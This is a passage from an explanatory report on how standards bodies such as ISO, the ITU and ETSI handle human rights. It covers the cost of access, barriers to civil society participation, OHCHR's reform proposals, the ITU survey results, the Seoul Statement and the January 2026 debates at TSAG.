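The scholarly article *Is it really all about the money* notes that European standards bodies depend on sales to pay for their work. IBF Solutions warns that free access would cost national bodies income and probably reduce funding for the committees that write the standards. It also warns that European and international standards could diverge, because CEN and CENELEC would find it harder to adopt texts that ISO still sells. ISO and the IEC add that the World Trade Organization's agreement gives them tasks, and that WTO members don't expect them to do this work for free.

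Sales income also gives ISO some independence. If governments funded it instead, they might expect more say over the content of its standards, which should concern rights groups that dislike state control at the ITU.

Some other standards bodies publish their standards for free. The Internet Society funds the IETF, whose standards anyone can use without charge, and the ITU gives its Recommendations away but charges for membership. If ISO stopped selling standards and charged participants more to make up the revenue, a small rights group might be able to read the standards for free but not afford to help shape them.

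The funding argument may explain why nearly finished drafts are kept secret, since people could plausibly read one instead of buying the standard, but it doesn't justify withholding the list of organisations that sent experts.

### How the barriers differ from the ITU's

| | ITU | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can keep a group out | Its home government, or the ITU Council if it needs a fee waiver | Its national standards body, or the committee's voting countries if it seeks liaison status |
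| Main costs | Membership fee and staff time | Staff time, travel, any national fee and the price of texts |
| Who sees drafts | Mostly members | National bodies, their experts and liaison organisations |
| Finished text | Free | Usually for sale |

Whether ISO or the ITU is harder to enter depends on the country a group works in. A national standards body can be a private organisation, so a group that criticises its government's surveillance may be heard there even if the government would block it at the ITU. It may also pay much less. But a group that becomes an ITU sector member can submit proposals under its own name, while in a national body's mirror committee it first has to persuade its own country to make the argument.

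## What reforms have been proposed, and which have been adopted?

The fullest list of proposed reforms is in OHCHR's 2023 report, which makes non-binding recommendations to governments, standards bodies, companies and civil society. Some would have standards bodies check their drafts for effects on human rights, and others would let more people read drafts and help write them. By early December 2026, ISO, the IEC and the ITU had promised in general terms to consider human rights in AI standards. The ITU also had a draft set of screening questions but hadn't adopted them.

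### Human rights review

OHCHR wants each standards body to commit itself publicly to respecting human rights, and then to check its standards from first proposal to everyday use:

1. Screen proposals early to find projects that pose a high risk.
2. Assess how a risky draft could affect people's rights, and act on the findings.
3. Monitor the standard's effects after adoption, and amend it if necessary.
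4. Provide a remedy for harm, and let people appeal against decisions that break the body's commitments.

In 2023, OHCHR knew of no standards body with such an appeal procedure. It suggested ICANN's framework for considering the global public interest as a possible starting point.

OHCHR also recommends reviews that look across many standards, because features that are harmless individually can do damage together. In browser fingerprinting, for example, a website combines small details of a visitor's browser configuration, none of which identifies anyone on its own, to recognise the same person later. The World Wide Web Consortium already reviews standards from many of its working groups for privacy, security and accessibility, and asks the public for comments.

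OHCHR's later study, *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025), sets out four "building blocks": inclusive participation, institutional changes that build in human rights, closer collaboration between the groups involved, and human rights as guiding policy. It expects each standards body to adapt these measures to its own mandate. OHCHR's slides *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (July 2026) describe practical tools, including flagging drafts that raise human rights issues and adding labels to standards, as some organisations do for the UN's development goals. Labelling takes little effort, but it wouldn't stop a harmful draft from being adopted.

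### Who already does this?

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has the model closest to what reformers want at the ITU. The ITU secretariat's *Comparative study* describes ETSI checkpoints when members approve a new project, when the draft is mature, and just before publication. Each time, participants ask whether the work is likely to affect human rights. If so, ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that they consult an expert before going on.

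The study described the checkpoints as a plan. By late January 2026, ETSI's board had approved the checklist, but nobody had tested it, according to ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026). TSAG is the group that advises on ITU-T's working methods.

Some engineers fear that such checks would slow their work. The four-week last call on the ITU's fast track is hardly enough time to find an expert, consult the people affected and rewrite a draft. But drafting can take much longer, as it did for the foundation model standard F.748.77, so an early check could run alongside it. OHCHR asserts in its slides that human rights don't slow standards work at all, but it gives no figures. The results of an ETSI trial would be better evidence.

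A research group affiliated with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) produced two documents, RFC 8280 and RFC 9620, with methods for working out how an internet protocol could help or harm human rights. They are not IETF standards and are not binding, but people have used them to assess protocols. Every IETF specification must have a section on security, but the ITU study found no equivalent rule for human rights.

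The IETF generally treats protecting a right as an engineering problem. For example, abusive partners can hide Bluetooth trackers in someone's belongings, so engineers have worked on ways to counter unwanted tracking while keeping the devices useful for finding lost keys. They could do this without first agreeing on a theory of human rights.

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, helped bring a misuse assessment to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition's standard attaches a record of origin and edits to photos and videos. The record can help viewers spot a fake, but it could also expose someone who films a police beating. OHCHR recommends the assessment as a model, for both its content and the way the coalition developed it. OHCHR doesn't say whether the assessment changed the standard.

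### An illustration: facial recognition at ETSI's checkpoints

Chinese companies brought the facial recognition draft to the ITU, not to ETSI. Suppose a similar draft, including a requirement to store people's race and skin colour, went through ETSI's three checkpoints.

| Stage | What the check could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New project | The aim of identifying people in public places | The race field, which nobody has written yet |
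| Mature draft | The fields for race and skin colour, and any list of police uses | An open-ended field that buyers could later use for race |
| Before publication | Late additions, or fields that the drafters had agreed to delete | Faults in the basic design, which are expensive to fix by then |

If the checks worked, the drafters would delete the race field and the police uses from the standard. The published version might then cover only image quality, storage and matching accuracy. A police force could still buy a compliant system, load it with photographs of people who attended a protest, and look for them at railway stations. It could also run separate software on the stored images to sort faces by ethnicity. Reviewers would not find these harms in the text because they come from how the police use the system.

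Critics of review have a point when they say that engineers can't predict distant effects. In a survey of ITU study group leaders and staff, published by ITU (2025), one respondent called finding indirect harms "an epic task" and gave the example of X.509, the certificate format behind HTTPS. It protects ordinary users, but criminals also use it to hide the messages that control their attacks.

This is a good reason to monitor standards after adoption, but not to skip the earlier checks. The problem with a compulsory field for race, for example, is easy to foresee. Engineers can also consider misuse in advance, as they already do when they write the IETF's security sections.

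The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method is better suited to assessing harm in deployment than a checklist for draft standards. It assesses an AI system in the setting where people will use it, including how severe, likely and reversible the harm could be. According to the ITU study, the IEC has contributed to HUDERIA and is using it to learn how impact assessment could inform standards. A police force could apply such a method before switching on its cameras, but someone, most likely a legislature, would have to require it.

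### Wider participation

OHCHR wants standards bodies to publish their working documents, drafts, minutes, participant lists and correspondence, and to make finished standards available to everyone, ideally for free. The ITU does only the second, and ISO generally does neither. OHCHR wants the same rules to apply to national mirror committees, which would help a group like the Brazilian one.

OHCHR asks ITU members to reconsider the rule that lets a state object to the membership of a civil society group based in its territory. OHCHR traces this rule to the ITU Convention, a treaty, so the secretariat can't drop it on its own. The governments that benefit from the rule would have to agree to change it.

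OHCHR proposes lower fees, fee waivers and travel funds to make participation more affordable. The ITU already offers a limited fee waiver. CADE's *ITU updates guidelines for remote participation in standards meetings* reports that ITU-T has revised its guidance for hybrid and fully virtual meetings, including those of study groups. By attending remotely, a group in Nairobi could avoid the cost of a week in Geneva, but it would still need a membership or a place in a delegation. It would also need good English, because the ITU doesn't provide interpretation for most of the detailed drafting work.

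The EU has gone further with its 2012 standardisation regulation, which provides for funding of four organisations that represent trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses. They take part in technical work at CEN and CENELEC and have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts. Unlike the ETSI checklist, this arrangement is based on binding law. The organisations already take part in JTC 21, the committee working on standards for the AI Act.

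None of the four is a general human rights organisation, however, so rights groups that want a seat in JTC 21 have to find another route, as Equinet did with its liaison status. The scheme would also be hard to copy at ISO or the ITU. The EU commissions standards to support its own laws and has a budget to pay for participation, but no world legislature does the same for international standards. Governments could still choose to pay for civil society groups to take part, as OHCHR recommends.

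OHCHR's last request is for published data on participants' gender, country and type of organisation. The ITU publishes some of this data, such as the share of women among participants in ITU-T study groups, which was 27% in 2022 and 2023. Figures on civil society would be just as useful. OHCHR found only "a few" civil society organisations on the study groups' membership lists, and regular counts would show whether any of these reforms was working.

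### What do ITU study group leaders think?

In May 2025 Austria, Belgium and other members asked TSAG for a survey of study group leaders and a comparison with other standards bodies. TSAG agreed, provided that the secretariat kept to its existing budget and mandate. The secretariat wrote the survey with OHCHR and sent it in September to the chairs and vice-chairs of the study groups and TSAG and to their support staff, about 120 people in all.

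Only 55 people replied, mostly people who already run the system. Governments and regulators supplied 23 of the replies, and ITU staff supplied 13. The form had no category for civil society, and nobody chose the one for academia. People who cared about human rights were probably more likely to answer, so the results may overstate support.

In the ITU survey, 84% of the 50 people who answered the question considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work. But only 33% of 49 knew of any process, guidance or internal discussion in their group for dealing with human rights issues, and that figure overstates how many knew of formal procedures. When asked for examples, one person mentioned a paper on captioning services, and another said the group had no written guidance and relied on having knowledgeable people in the room.

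Informal review can work. According to one respondent, human rights specialists on some national delegations objected to the wording of a Chinese proposal that became X.1451, a security standard, and China agreed to their request to rewrite it. But the specialists declined to offer general training because they didn't think they could reproduce the result on a larger scale. If they are right, whether a draft gets corrected may depend on whether a government happens to send someone with the right expertise.

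The survey also asked what support would help. Of the 42 people who answered, 79% wanted examples from other standards bodies, 62% wanted training and 62% wanted an AI tool to review drafts. Only 10% chose accountability mechanisms. Such mechanisms would constrain the respondents, so their low support is unsurprising and is weak evidence about whether the ITU needs them.

The secretariat's proposals mostly followed these preferences. It suggested checklists, training, webinars, a label for standards that take account of human rights, and a trial of an AI review tool. It also suggested a dedicated human rights contact, although only 14% had asked for one. It did not propose broader participation, which 29% had wanted.

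### The Seoul Statement

ISO, the IEC and the ITU launched the Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025 at a summit attended by about 270 people from 49 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains the full text. The three bodies pledge to "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights", and they accept that AI standards should be "developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". They also promise to give more attention to the social setting in which people use AI, to strengthen an inclusive community around standards, and to work with companies on training.

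This is probably the clearest joint commitment the three have made on the subject. But it contains no procedure, deadline or budget, so a rights group couldn't use it to challenge a particular draft. It also describes international standards development as already "inclusive", although a month earlier the ITU secretariat's own comparative study had found that access to documents and decisions was effectively "pay-to-play" in many standards bodies.

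Civil society groups continued to press for a larger role. ECNL's *Open letter ITU AI Commission* (July 2026) praised the ITU and other UN bodies for their efforts to include civil society in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It argued that perspectives often dismissed as non-technical are critical to making AI governance reflect people's needs and rights.

### From a checklist to draft guidelines

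The ITU's members had an early chance to act on the Seoul Statement at TSAG's meeting in January 2026. The EU, its 27 member countries, Georgia, Montenegro and Ukraine proposed developing a checklist for assessing the human rights effects of standards. The working party discussed the proposal at length but did not reach agreement.

Some delegations argued that ITU-T should keep to technical work and leave human rights assessments to member states or other UN bodies. Participants also raised concerns about "political risks" and extra work for study groups, and many did not understand what the checklist would contain. The ITU report doesn't name the delegations that objected.

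The fear of politicisation has some basis, because governments disagree about what human rights require and one could use a review to delay a rival's proposal. But a draft that recommends whom the police should look for is already political, even without a human rights review. The ITU study attributes most complaints about politicisation to engineers' uncertainty about how to translate rights into technical requirements. That may be true of engineers, but it is a less convincing explanation of governments' complaints, since the same study reports that some states resist explicit links between standards and human rights at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe.

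The general idea behind the checklist has support outside Europe, although the list of sponsors made it easy to see the checklist as a European project. At an earlier Plenipotentiary Conference, 54 countries, including Australia, Canada and Ghana, called for a human rights-based approach to standards and more transparent ITU procedures, according to Digital Watch's *54 countries outline support for human-centric approach*.

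TSAG's members also disagreed in January about how much support a new project should need. ITU's *Draft Report of RG-WM meeting "Working Methods"* (2026) records that China, Russia, Brazil, Nigeria and others wanted any two members to be enough, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Sweden and others wanted the two to come from different countries. The second rule would make proposers win support from another country before work began, though it would not be a human rights check. Under that rule, the AI agent standard F.748.46, whose three listed supporters were all Chinese, would have needed a supporter from another country. The meeting sent the revised working methods forward with the issue marked as contentious.

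In July 2026 an OHCHR official presented a different version of the checklist idea, in the form of draft ITU-T guidelines, to the IETF's human rights research group. The guidelines contain 15 screening questions and, like ETSI's checks, cover three stages of the work, which are before drafting starts, when a draft is available and before adoption. They also provide for a paragraph on human rights considerations and include practical examples and profiles of typical users. The guidelines build on an existing ITU guide to accessibility, so the format is familiar to engineers. The draft answers the complaint in January that nobody knew what a checklist would contain.

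OHCHR invited comments by email, so organizations could suggest changes without paying for ITU membership. But such guidelines would probably be voluntary, so a study group could answer all 15 questions, find a serious risk and still approve the draft.

In January, the chair of TSAG's working methods group also said that delegations could take the matter to a higher level, such as the Plenipotentiary Conference. That conference met in Doha in November, and 158 member states signed its Final Acts. The priorities CircleID reported don't include human rights review, but outsiders can't yet check whether the resolutions mention it. The working methods group is due to meet on 15 December 2026. TSAG probably can't adopt the guidelines before its next full meeting, which ITU lists for 11 January 2027.
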